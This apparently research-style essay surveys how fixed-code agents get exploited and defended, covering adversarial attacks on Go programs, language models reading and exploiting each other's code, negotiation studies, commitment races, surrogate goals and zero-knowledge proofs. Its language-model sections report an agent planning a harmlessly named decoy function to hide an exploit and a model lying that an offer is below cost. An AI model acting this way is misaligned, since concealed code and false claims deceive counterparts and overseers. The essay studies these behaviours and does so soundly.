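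One comparison comes close to measuring how much accurate prediction helps an attacker. Against a KataGo that used eight search steps, the first attacker won 88 per cent of games when it simulated KataGo exactly, but only 15 per cent when it wrongly assumed that KataGo was not searching. Exact simulation also took about eight times as much computation, which may account for some of the difference. The second attacker gained nothing from exact simulation in tests of up to 128 steps, the most that Wang and colleagues had the computing resources to run.

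Once someone has found such a weakness, others can exploit it without a copy of the agent. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90 per cent of his games against a KataGo program run by someone else. The attacker itself won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two strong programs it had never played. These rates are low, but the attacker loses to amateurs, and such a player would normally have no chance against these programs. Keeping an agent's weights secret may therefore give limited protection if a similar agent is public.

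Unlike the fixed program in matching pennies, KataGo loses because it misjudges certain positions. Both players in Go see the whole board, so a perfect player could publish its code and lose nothing, even without secret randomness. Access to a copy of KataGo let the attacker find the positions it misjudges, and nearly all the attacker's wins are extracted losses.

### Attempts to defend Go programs

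In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The old attacker then lost all 50 games against a newer network that used 32 search steps. After more training against the improved networks, the attacker won 47 per cent of 400 games, even when KataGo used 4,096 steps.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence again along with two others. For one, they spent nine rounds alternating between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. For the other, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of network from KataGo's, in case the weakness came from the network's design. They then froze each resulting program and trained new attackers against it.

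| Defence | Search steps per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions, December 2023 network | 512 | 91% |
| Same network, different attacker | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on attack positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Same network, different attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

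The attacker in the first row found a new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. The others used variations on the ring. Human players find these variations about equally easy to handle, but a network that had learned to stop one often lost to another. Since changing the type of network didn't help, Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is the training method, in which a program plays only against itself and may never explore such positions.

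The defences did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 81 per cent of games at 512 steps won only 4 per cent at 4,096. But it had needed less than 5 per cent of the computation that went into the defended network. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation. However, a defender who freezes the weights again gives the next attacker a new fixed target. One remedy they suggest is to keep updating the program while attackers look for its weaknesses, which means its weights would no longer be frozen.

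*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested networks that combine the two designs, but only against Wang and colleagues' existing attacker, so the results can't show how the networks would do against a new one. No published Go program seems to have withstood newly trained attackers.

### Language models that read each other's programs

Go is zero-sum, so these experiments can't show an agent missing out on cooperation, but experiments with language models can. Until recently, reading an opponent's arbitrary code was of little practical use. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received one another's source code, and the top three ignored it and played at random.

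In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) measured how well language models read such code. They collected 239 programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, and asked models whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, answering correctly for 88.0 per cent of programs when comments and descriptive class names were removed, and 84.2 per cent when meaningless strings replaced all the names. The models made more mistakes on programs that chose at random. Newer models would probably do better, but even o4-mini read code well enough to be useful as a verifier.

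Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had pairs of agents, both running the model Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. In the first game, each player scored 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 5 and the cooperator 0. In the second game, the agents collected coins on a grid, and a player who took the other's coin gained 1 point while the other lost 2. Each of the ten runs had ten matches. Before each match, an agent saw its opponent's previous program and could rewrite its own. The programs could also read each other's current code as they played.

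The researchers told some agents simply to maximize their score, some to do so cooperatively, and some to use deception where it helped. The deceptive agents and those told simply to maximize their score both exploited the cooperative agents moderately, but the deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents. The paper plots the average payoffs but does not list them.

In one coin match, an agent took advantage of what it had read in its opponent's program. It noted that the program was deterministic, always went for the most attractive coin and didn't react to the code it was shown. The agent then wrote a program that predicted the opponent's next step and chose the best reply. It also planned to hide this behind a decoy function with a harmless name, but the finished program doesn't include the decoy.

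This is how a counterpart would exploit a verified disposition, but the paper doesn't report the score of that match. The opponent could also rewrite its program before the next match, whereas a fixed-code agent would have faced the same prediction every time. Since every agent could see both code and past moves, we can't tell from the experiment how much any of them gained from the code alone. After the first match, the programs used the opponent's code much less and relied more on the moves played so far.

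Reading code also helped agents cooperate. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked pairs of agents running DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar programs, without letting the agents coordinate. Over ten runs of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5 per cent of their moves, although their texts differed, which would have prevented two CliqueBots from ever cooperating. But both agents in each pair had the same instructions, so the result doesn't show how their programs would fare against one designed to exploit them. Like the small programs in Duclaux and colleagues' simulations, these programs met only a narrow range of opponents.

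### Strategies written in plain language

Glass replaced programs with short documents in English. One player, the dictator, has 60 units and either shares them equally or takes them all. The dictator's decision can depend on the recipient's document. Claude Opus 4.6 reads both documents and works out what the dictator's strategy requires. A player that receives v units scores ln(1 + v), so sharing gives each player 3.43, while taking all 60 gives the dictator 4.11 and the recipient 0.

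Each of the nine strategies played both roles against every strategy, including itself. The totals below follow from Glass's payoff formula and table of decisions. Mirror shares with any strategy that would share with it.

| Strategy | Shares with | Receives a share from | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | 8 | 8 | 59.1 |
| Always shares | 9 | 5 | 48.1 |
| Always takes | 0 | 1 | 40.4 |

Four strategies took from the one that always shares. One takes from everybody. The other three share with some recipients, but their rules exclude a strategy that ignores how others behave. Those three verified the unconditional sharer's disposition and took from it as a direct result, which lowered its score by 10.3 points, most of the gap between it and Mirror. The 10.3 points could be a loss caused by verification or a gain the sharer missed, because the three strategies' rules don't specify how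 to treat a recipient whose document can't be read. The size of the effect also depends on the mix of strategies, since the sharer would have done much better in a tournament without those three.

A counterpart may not need a document to recognise an unconditional cooperator. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 plays a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against opponents whose fixed strategies it has to work out from their moves. In one example, from round 14 against an opponent that always cooperates, the model's probability of defecting rises sharply once it has identified the opponent's strategy. The model inferred the disposition from play without verifying it, and a single example can't show how often this happens.

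### Bargaining with one-sided knowledge

A bargainer can know the other side's private information, such as the highest price a buyer can afford, or its disposition, such as a buyer's habit of raising its offer after every refusal. A seller who knows that a buyer can pay 100 still doesn't know whether the buyer will refuse 95. Recent experiments with language models mostly concern private information.

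Knowing a counterpart's preferences or limits doesn't always help an agent negotiate. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told some agents their partner's preferences in negotiations over several issues. The agents understood the preferences early but did not reliably get better deals, and the informed side often gave up more for less in return. Opening offers strongly influenced the final agreements. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) similarly notes that language models often fail to exploit a counterpart's limit even when they know it.

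Some models try to exploit what they know about a counterpart. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a supplier that knows a buyer's deadline and price limit opens with a price just below that limit. Models can also protect private information by lying. In one negotiation in *Who Should Know What?* (2026), a seller running Claude Sonnet 5 rejects an offer of 26 by falsely claiming that it is below cost. An agent has no comparable way to mislead a counterpart that holds a copy of its weights and knows its instructions.

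Other studies find that models bargain in characteristic ways, which a counterpart could exploit if it knew which model it faced. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares models from three providers in supply-chain negotiations. As buyers, Gemini exceeded a theoretical benchmark by an average of 21.5 percentage points, Qwen by 15.0 and GPT by 9.5. According to *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), a small model without special training often concedes too much as soon as it meets resistance. Nobody told the counterparts in these studies what to expect, so the results show ordinary differences and weaknesses in bargaining.

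*Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) uses a design closer to the Go experiments, training sellers against a frozen language-model buyer over contracts with seven to ten issues. Higher profit against that buyer would show that a seller had learned to exploit the buyer's particular disposition only if the seller also did much worse against other buyers, as the Go attacker does against amateurs. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a trained negotiator with 30 billion parameters earned more than twice the reward of much larger models. It also did well against opponents it had not met in training, which suggests general skill.

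There seems to be no published experiment in which one language model bargains after reading the other's instructions or reasoning, or after learning which model it faces. Outside bargaining, *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that signals of similarity can lead language models to cooperate, but in that case being recognised helps a model rather than harming it.

A direct test would be fairly simple. The seller would know the buyer's price limit in every negotiation but read the buyer's instructions in only half of them. Any difference in the average price would then come from knowing the buyer's disposition, not its limit. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* already measures the loss from a disclosure in a similar way, by replaying a negotiation with and without the sentence that reveals the information.

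## Defences that change the disposition

The most direct defence against exploitation is for the agent to replace the disposition being exploited with a better one. AIXItl would win both of Soares's games if it could temporarily turn into a simpler program, and a causal agent would keep its money in the Adversarial Offer if it could become an agent that never buys. However, a program that can rewrite itself can also do itself lasting damage.

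### When rewriting is safe

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) asked whether an agent that could rewrite itself at any time would harm its own prospects. In their model, each action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of the policy it will use from the next step on. An agent that keeps choosing its current policy behaves like one with fixed code.

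Whether an agent that can rewrite itself keeps its goal depends on how it evaluates its plans. Suppose a chess program finds a bug that lets it replace its goal with one that any outcome satisfies perfectly. If it judges the future by whatever goal it will have then, it makes the switch and stops trying to win. If it plans as though a rewrite had no effect on its later choices, it is indifferent to rewriting and may wreck itself by accident. If it foresees the effects of a rewrite and judges them by its present goal, it doesn't use the bug, because a successor satisfied by any result would win fewer games. Everitt and colleagues prove that however this last kind of agent rewrites itself, its later actions serve its original goal as well as those its first policy would have chosen.

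The proof assumes that the agent's perceptions don't depend on its rewrites. This holds when the counterpart responds only to the agent's actions, but in that case fixed code is no handicap anyway. In the Precommitment game, Omega responds to the contents of Rob's registers, so the assumption fails and the theorem doesn't apply. An agent that planned in the same careful way and knew about Omega's check would have a reason to rewrite itself before the inspection.

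It also assumes that the agent always finds the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, replaced this with an agent whose choices may fall short of the best by up to ε. The agent can earn up to 1 per step, and it multiplies the value of rewards by a discount factor γ for each step it has to wait. After t steps of possible rewriting, the most it can have lost, compared with the best it could still achieve, is roughly

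min(ε/γ<sup>t−1</sup>, 1/(1 − γ)).

The loss can grow because the agent discounts the future. A loss of L at step t counts for only γ<sup>t−1</sup>L today, so a rewrite that ruins the distant future may look like a tiny mistake. With ε at 0.01 and γ at 0.9, the possible loss starts at 0.01 and grows tenfold about every 22 steps. By step 67 it reaches 10, which is everything the agent could have earned.

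A slightly wrong goal is less dangerous. If the agent optimizes perfectly but its goal has an error of 0.01 in the same example, its loss never exceeds about 0.2. Tětek and colleagues stress that their bounds describe the worst case and that many agents would do better. Still, real agents make poor choices, so letting an agent rewrite all of itself at any time is a risky way to recover the $99 that AIXItl misses in the Precommitment game.

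### Binding one action at a time

A much smaller change is often enough. Omega's template binds Rob for a single action, and a counterpart can check a small commitment more easily than a whole program. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study promises whose breach is visible in the play of the game. One kind is disarmament, a commitment not to take certain actions. In the earlier game with rows and columns, giving up the action Up would commit the row player to Down and raise its payoff from 2 to 3. An owner could do this for a fixed-code agent by disconnecting the control for Up, without changing the program.

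An enforceable contract changes an action's payoff but leaves the action available. Suppose that in HeatingUp, Rob deposits 1.5 with a third party, who returns it unless Rob exploits Omega. Rob then gets 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 from exploiting and 2 from cooperating. Omega can safely cooperate even with a hot machine, if it is willing to rely on the contract instead of the thermometer. Making the deposit is an ordinary action, so AIXItl could learn to do it. The deposit recovers the whole forgone gain of 1 without changing AIXItl's code.

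A contract can also prevent an extracted loss. In the earlier bargaining example, a counterpart that has read the agent's code offers it only 1 unit out of 10. If the agent had a contract to give a third party 5 units if it accepted less than 4, accepting 1 would leave it with −4. It would refuse, so the counterpart would do better to offer 4.

All of this relies on a third party who can detect a breach and collect the penalty. Parfit's hitchhiker is in trouble because there is no such person in the desert. The third party must also be unwilling to release the agent from its promise, since the counterpart could offer them a share of the savings to do so. The agent could just as easily use this method to make an unreasonable demand, such as by promising to pay a penalty if it accepts less than 9.

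### Choosing the policy before anyone looks

A designer who can still change an agent's code can avoid many of these difficulties by giving it a better decision rule. One candidate is functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares set out in 2017. A functional agent chooses the output of its decision rule that would have the best results, including anything other parties do because they predicted that output, whereas a causal agent considers what a particular act would bring about.

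In the Adversarial Offer, a functional agent reasons that if its rule selects a box, the seller has probably foreseen this and left that box empty, so the agent keeps its money. It also pays the driver who rescued it from the desert once they reach the city, because the driver would have left it behind if its rule had been to refuse payment.

The theory doesn't treat every correlation as a reason to act. When the letter about termites arrives, an evidential agent pays but a functional agent refuses. The functional agent's rule affects whether the predictor sends the letter, but not whether there are termites, so a rule of paying would only cost it money.

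In these cases, an agent that follows functional decision theory gains without rewriting itself, because it runs the same program throughout and reaches the same conclusion before and after the counterpart inspects it. An agent that follows causal decision theory would need to change itself before the prediction and then keep itself from changing back.

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, goes further by having the agent choose a complete policy based on its initial beliefs. In the counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, she pays the agent $10,000 only if she predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. An agent that sees tails gains nothing by paying, but the policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average, so an updateless agent pays the $100.

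Critics find some of the resulting advice absurd. In 2019 the philosopher William MacAskill described an agent that must take one of two open boxes. Taking the right-hand box costs $100. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases has put a bomb in the left-hand box if she predicted that the agent would take the right. The agent can see that the bomb is there. Under functional decision theory, it should still take the left-hand box and burn to death, because a rule of taking that box saves $100 in almost every case. Defenders answer that agents with this rule practically never see a bomb. That is a good reason for a designer to choose the rule: even if the agent's life is valued at $10 billion, the risk of death adds only a hundred-trillionth of a dollar to the rule's expected cost. But it does little for an agent already facing the bomb, and the two sides again disagree about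 whether to assess the policy or the act.

MacAskill also doubted that there is always a fact about whether two machines compute the same function. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows none, and the reverse. Whether it runs the same algorithm seems to depend on what its users mean by the sign. This is less of a problem when the counterpart holds an exact copy of the agent's code, but many predictors rely on a rough model, and the theory has no precise criterion for when such a model shares the agent's rule. There is also no agreed way to work out what would follow if a deterministic program gave an output that it does not in fact give, the same gap that Soares found in theories of embedded agents.

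An updateless agent's policy can also be no better than the beliefs behind it. Suppose an agent initially gives a 2 per cent chance to a world in which someone pays $10,000 to agents that would give away $100 in every other world. Giving the money away then has an expected value of $200 − $98, or $102, so the agent will give away the $100 even after learning for certain that it lives in one of the other worlds.

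Neither theory solves HeatingUp, because a functional agent considers how others respond to its output, while Omega responds to the heat from computing that output. The designer would still have to add something like the quick check for a thermometer described earlier.

### Refusing threats

Functional and updateless agents also tend to refuse threats. In the earlier example, the agent loses 10 if it yields and 20 if the threatener punishes it. But a threatener that has verified that the agent will refuse has no reason to make the threat, since it would lose 5 by punishing the agent and gain nothing. The agent therefore avoids the loss, and its fixed code makes the refusal more believable because nobody can talk the agent out of it.

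The defence depends on threateners responding to what they learn about the agent. Suppose a share z of threateners have fixed code and threaten everyone. An agent that always yields still loses 10 in every encounter. An agent that always refuses loses 20 to these threateners and nothing to the others, which averages 20z. Refusing is the better policy only if z is below one half. Threateners can therefore gain by being known to ignore the agent's disposition, as long as agents can still adapt to them.

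An agent that refuses threats also has to recognise them. Suppose two agents are dividing $100, the second has no use for more than $50, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two gains, gives each agent $50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could hope for, or about $67 for the first and $33 for the second. If the first agent has bound itself to punish anyone who offers it less than $67, and the second to punish anyone who offers it less than $50, each will regard the other's demand as bullying. Daniel Kokotajlo's 2019 essay *The Commitment Races problem* imagines two powerful AIs that bind themselves to these two standards in good faith, meet many years later, and end up at war.

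### The race to commit

The agents in Kokotajlo's essay, which care only about consequences, yield to credible threats and also threaten anyone who seems likely to give in. When two of them meet, the one that commits first can dictate terms to the other. Each therefore has a reason to commit as early as possible, before thinking hard about what it is committing to.

The game of Chicken shows what is at stake. The table lists the first driver's payoff first.

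| | Second driver dares | Second driver swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| **First driver swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

Suppose each driver can either lock its steering before seeing what the other has done, or wait. A driver that waits will swerve if the other has locked, and if both wait, both swerve. Let w be the chance that the other driver locks. Locking is worth 5(1 − w) − 9w, or 5 − 14w, and waiting is worth 3(1 − w) + w, or 3 − 2w. A driver should lock only if w is less than one sixth. If each driver locks one time in six, they crash in 1 of every 36 encounters.

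Drivers who make this calculation will race to commit only a little. Kokotajlo is more worried about agents that commit before they have made it. In his account, an agent yields to whatever commitments it has learned about by the time it makes its own, so it can gain by committing before it studies the other side, even if the other side committed earlier. Adopting an updateless policy amounts to making many commitments at once, based on what the agent believed at the time.

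One objection is that capable agents would foresee the disaster and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that the same incentive pushes them to commit before they are wise enough to do so. He answers the objection that people seldom make devastating threats by saying that people can't easily bind themselves, whereas an AI might only need to alter its code. His example is a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but luckily couldn't make herself do it. He offers these arguments tentatively and is not certain that commitment races will be a big problem.

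Better verification may make the race worse. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that transparency can make aggressive commitments more credible and so more attractive, although it also lets agents verify cooperative ones. An agent with visible fixed code has in effect already locked its steering. If the code always dares, the agent gets 5 against every driver that can still choose and −9 against another agent that always dares. If the code always swerves, a driver that has read it will dare, and the agent gets 1. It would have got 3 against a driver that could not read the code and swerved.

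### Surrogate goals

Refusing threats puts the agent in conflict with the threatener. A surrogate goal is meant to make that conflict harmless. The owner makes the agent also care about something worthless, such as the survival of a particular file, exactly as much as it cares about the thing a threatener would normally attack. A threatener can then threaten to delete the file instead. According to Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post.

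Suppose the agent in the earlier example yields 60 per cent of the time. With ordinary threats, its owner loses 10 when it yields and 20 when it refuses, or 14 on average. If the threatener switches to the file, the agent yields just as often, but the owner loses nothing when it refuses, so the average loss falls to 6. The threatener has no reason to object, because it still gains 4 on average if it loses 5 by deleting the file, and slightly more if it loses less. But the owner still loses 10 whenever the agent yields, so this defence prevents only the loss from threats that are carried out.

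A surrogate goal works only if the threatener believes the agent has it. Because threats against the file don't harm the owner, the owner is tempted to secretly tell the agent to ignore them, and a threatener that suspects this will go back to the real target. Code that the threatener can read and the owner can't secretly change removes this suspicion, so the agent's fixed and visible disposition helps protect its owner.

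*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) examines how to build surrogate goals into language-model agents. The aim is an agent that responds the same way to threats against the surrogate goal as to threats against the real target. If a threatener doesn't notice the surrogate goal and threatens the real target, the agent behaves as it would have without one. According to the paper, the owner also doesn't have to judge the strength of its bargaining position, as it would before committing the agent never to give in.

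### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements, which Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) developed in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* for people who send representatives to play a game for them. A safe Pareto improvement changes the game or the representatives' instructions so that every player is at least as well off, and some are better off, no matter how the representatives would otherwise have played.

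The word "safe" matters because players may disagree about what would happen otherwise. In Chicken, both drivers would benefit from avoiding a crash, so they might agree to toss a coin for who swerves, which is worth 3 to each. But a driver who expects to dare while the other swerves expects to get 5, and will refuse the coin toss. If both drivers expect this, no outcome will satisfy them both.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, get round this with a token game. They add an action to Chicken, conceding, that only the second driver can take. It gives the second driver 0 and the first driver 8, whatever the first driver does. The second driver would never concede, since swerving always gives it more. Before the game, the drivers sign a binding agreement that each will write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and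 that the two words will determine what they actually do and who pays whom.

| Words on paper | Payoffs without the agreement | What the drivers do under it | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | Both dare with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve | −2, −2 |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | Second concedes, first pays it 3 | 5, 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | Second concedes, first pays it 5 | 3, 5 |
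| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | Second concedes, first pays it 4 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. The drivers therefore face the same strategic problem as before, and writing "dare" is still the better choice only if the other driver's chance of doing so is below one sixth. If they write what they would otherwise have done, neither can end up worse off, and at least one gains in every case. Drivers can therefore sign whether they expect to win or lose. The agreement deliberately keeps some risk of a crash, because both drivers would write "dare" if two dares carried no penalty.

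The method assumes that people play games with the same structure alike. It also requires an inefficiency to remove. In ordinary Chicken, where nobody can concede, every outcome except the crash already gives the players the maximum total of 6. Making the crash less harmful would encourage daring, and the other payoffs could not all be raised to match because their total is already at the maximum.

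Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest bringing in an outsider in such cases. Suppose the drivers agree that if both write "dare", they will both swerve instead and each pay the outsider 12. Each then gets 3 − 12 = −9, the same as in a crash, so their incentives don't change. If the outsider thinks there is a 1 in 36 chance of collecting the 24, the contract is worth about 0.67 to it, and it can pay each driver 0.3 in advance. Both drivers are then better off by 0.3 in every outcome. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that such an arrangement exists for essentially any game in which the players' payoffs don't always add up to the same total.

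Programs that can read each other's code may not need a separate agreement. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes programs that first work out what their default versions would do. If the result would be wasteful for both, and each verifies that the other is built to renegotiate, they switch to an outcome that is better for both. A fixed-code agent can take part if its designer included this renegotiation step.

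Agents may not adopt such improvements. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, warns that AIs, or the people overseeing them, may already have locked in commitments that rule the improvements out. An agent whose code was frozen without a provision for token games has ruled them out from the start. Even when everyone takes part, a safe Pareto improvement largely preserves the existing balance of power. In the example, a driver that gives way still does worse than the one that dares.

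### What an unpredictable coin protects

Randomising protects an agent whose counterpart profits from knowing its exact next move, as in matching pennies. It can also deter threats while reducing the agent's average loss if one is made anyway. The threatener in the earlier example profits only if the agent yields more than a third of the time. If the agent yields with probability 0.3, the threatener averages −0.5 per threat, so it has no reason to threaten if it can't predict whether the agent will yield this time. If it threatens anyway, the agent loses 17 on average, compared with 20 if it always refused. But a threatener that can predict each outcome will threaten whenever the agent is about to yield, and the agent will lose an average of 3 per encounter.

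Private randomisation can also protect cooperation. Kovařík and colleagues add the password problem to the partial trust game. If simulation reveals Bob's exact password, he refuses to do business, which leaves both players worse off than if Alice had walked out. If it reveals only his probabilities, both can profit as long as simulating him doesn't reduce Alice's payoff too much.

But the same coin lets Bob lower his robot's rate of cooperation, which is what ruined the simple game of trust. Randomising therefore protects against extracted losses but can increase forgone gains. Ideally, an agent would randomise its choice of password while remaining predictably honest.

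Besides keeping an agent's actions secret from the counterpart, randomising can protect an agent whose memory can be altered. Orseau and Ring give an example in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*. Suppose the agent has two possible actions, and the environment records which one it takes on the second step. From then on, the environment gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent takes the other action. Otherwise it gives no reward and restores the memory the agent had on the second step. A deterministic agent always does the same thing with the same memory, so it repeats its action forever and gets no reward, however intelligent it is. An agent that tosses a fair coin on each step takes the other action half the time and gets an average reward of 0.5 per step.

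A counterpart with a copy of an agent can do something similar by running the copy repeatedly from the same starting point. Orseau and Ring also show how an environment could question an agent and then erase the later part of its memory. The agent can prove that someone has tampered with its memory if it finds an action there that it would never have taken. But if it would have taken every remaining action, the memory looks genuine, and the environment has learned more than the agent can detect.

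This defence works only if the coin is truly random. Many programs calculate their "random" choices from a number in memory. If the environment restores the memory, it also restores that number, and the program makes the same choice again. A counterpart that can read the number can predict every toss. The agent therefore needs a source of randomness that the counterpart can neither read nor reset.

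## Defences that limit what can be verified

An owner who can't change an agent's disposition may still be able to limit what others learn about it. The owner can make the agent's signals less informative about its disposition, or reveal only the one fact the counterpart needs. Neither approach requires the agent to choose differently, so both suit an agent with fixed code.

### What secrecy can recover

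In the earlier notation, the counterpart sees a signal s(d) and makes the reply r(s(d)). If the owner makes the signal the same for every disposition, the counterpart can rely only on its existing beliefs about agents of this kind, so it always makes the same reply, r₀. The agent then gets u(a(d), r₀), the payoff it would have had if the counterpart could not observe its disposition.

Secrecy therefore prevents extracted losses, but it can't recover a forgone gain, because the counterpart grants that gain only after seeing a disposition it wants to reward. The table shows how this applies to the five cases compared earlier.

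| Game and fixed disposition | Loss that secrecy prevents | Gain still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Row and column game, always plays Up | 0 | 1.5 |
| HeatingUp, runs hot, Omega distrustful | 0 | 1 |
| Matching pennies, fixed sequence | 1 | 0 |
| HeatingUp, runs hot, Omega trusting | 2 | 0 |
| Business with a password the partner can learn | 100 | 0 |

Parfit's hitchhiker shows the same limit. If the driver gives rides only to people whose faces she can read, an honest hitchhiker who covers his face will die in the desert.

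### Hiding physical traces

Engineers developed most countermeasures against side channels to protect the secret keys in bank cards and similar devices. One is shielding, in which a metal enclosure blocks radio emissions and a filter on the power supply smooths out rapid changes in current. An ordinary wall is not enough, since the attack described earlier recovered the structure of neural networks through one. No enclosure can eliminate heat, because a machine that draws 300 watts must eventually give off 300 watts.

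Another countermeasure is to write programs whose running time doesn't depend on the secret. Suppose a lock compares an eight-letter password with a guess, one letter at a time, and stops at the first mistake. The time it takes shows how many letters were right, so an attacker can find the password in at most 208 guesses instead of 209 billion. Comparing all eight letters every time prevents this. That adds little time for a password, but a constant-time program always takes as long as its slowest case. If a calculation takes 1 millisecond for 90 per cent of inputs and 100 for the rest, it averages 10.9 milliseconds. Making every run take 100 milliseconds slows it down about ninefold.

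Power use can reveal a secret even when timing doesn't. To prevent this, a device can split each secret number into random parts that add up to it, and calculate with the parts separately. Anyone who measures a single part sees only a random number. But to multiply two secrets, the device has to multiply every part of one by every part of the other, which takes 9 multiplications with three parts each and 25 with five. Yuval Ishai, Amit Sahai and David Wagner published a general scheme of this kind in 2003. The computation it requires grows with the square of the number of simultaneous measurements it can withstand. Adding random noise takes less computation but gives weaker protection, because an observer can reduce the noise a hundredfold by averaging 10,000 recordings of the device's power use.

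These methods hide which secret a device is using, but not how much computation it is doing. In HeatingUp, for example, AIXItl's heat reveals nothing about which action it has chosen, but it still reveals the long search, and Omega reacts only to that search.

Opacity also impairs legitimate oversight, since measures that keep a rival from examining a machine can equally keep out its developers, auditors and inspectors.

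### Proving one fact and nothing else

To recover the forgone gains, the agent has to show something, and a zero-knowledge proof lets it show very little. Such a proof convinces another party that a statement is true without revealing anything more. Suppose a woman has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to a colour-blind man. She wants to convince him that they differ without telling him which is which. He puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then brings them out and asks whether he did. She can always answer correctly because she sees the colours. If the balls were the same colour, she would have to guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers he can be confident that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

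Proofs about programs often begin with a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) requires that nobody can learn the program from the commitment and that the owner can't later find a different program that matches it. The owner then proves a public statement about the committed program.

The PANDA system lets a neural network's owner prove that small changes to a particular input won't change how the network classifies it. For a network with more than 2.9 million parameters, the owner can produce the proof in 5 minutes and a verifier can check it in 10 seconds. Earlier work on fairness, a related property, handled networks with only about 100 parameters. But the language model that recognised an unconditional cooperator from its moves has 14 billion parameters, nearly 5,000 times as many as PANDA's largest network. PANDA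 uses whole-number arithmetic, so its guarantee covers a rounded version of the network. Resistance to small changes in one input is also a far simpler property than honesty in every deal.

Other systems prove facts about ordinary programs. A formal proof, written in Lean, that a secret program is safe could reveal parts of the program. *zkPi* (Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh, 2024) lets the owner show that such a proof exists without publishing it. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype that proves that a secret system meets a public specification of how it should behave over time.

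### A proof for the Precommitment game

A proof could replace Omega's register check without making Omega simulate Rob's program. In the type of proof that *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes, the checking time grows more slowly than the computation that the proof covers, so a small machine can verify the work of a large one. Rob would give Omega a commitment c and prove the following statement:

There is a memory state m, matching the commitment c, from which Rob's machine will output the command to drop its cargo on step 3, whatever input it receives.

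Without the last clause, a program could keep the cargo after seeing something unexpected. Botworld limits how many instructions a processor runs per timestep, so each possible run is finite, but a proof that covers every input may be much harder to produce.

Omega also needs to know that the formula in the proof describes Rob's real program. *Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* (2026) points out that in an existing method, if the owner keeps the formula secret, the verifier can't tell whether it represents the program. The owner could then give a valid proof about something irrelevant. Rob's proof therefore has to include the step from the committed memory to its behaviour under Botworld's public rules.

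Finally, the program in the envelope has to be the one that runs. Cryptography alone can't establish this, because Rob could commit to an honest program and load a different one. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes how a verifier can check a neural network's output against committed weights by following a random path from the output back to the input. The paper assumes that the commitment to the correct weights is sound. The check also comes after the output, when Omega has already dropped its $100. It could still be useful if Rob had put down a deposit that it would lose for cheating.

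Botworld's inspect command currently returns Rob's whole memory. A modified version could return only a commitment to that memory, which the simulator would calculate itself so that Omega would know it matched Rob's actual memory. The nearest equivalent for a real computer is a chip that reports a fingerprint of the program it has loaded, but Omega would then have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

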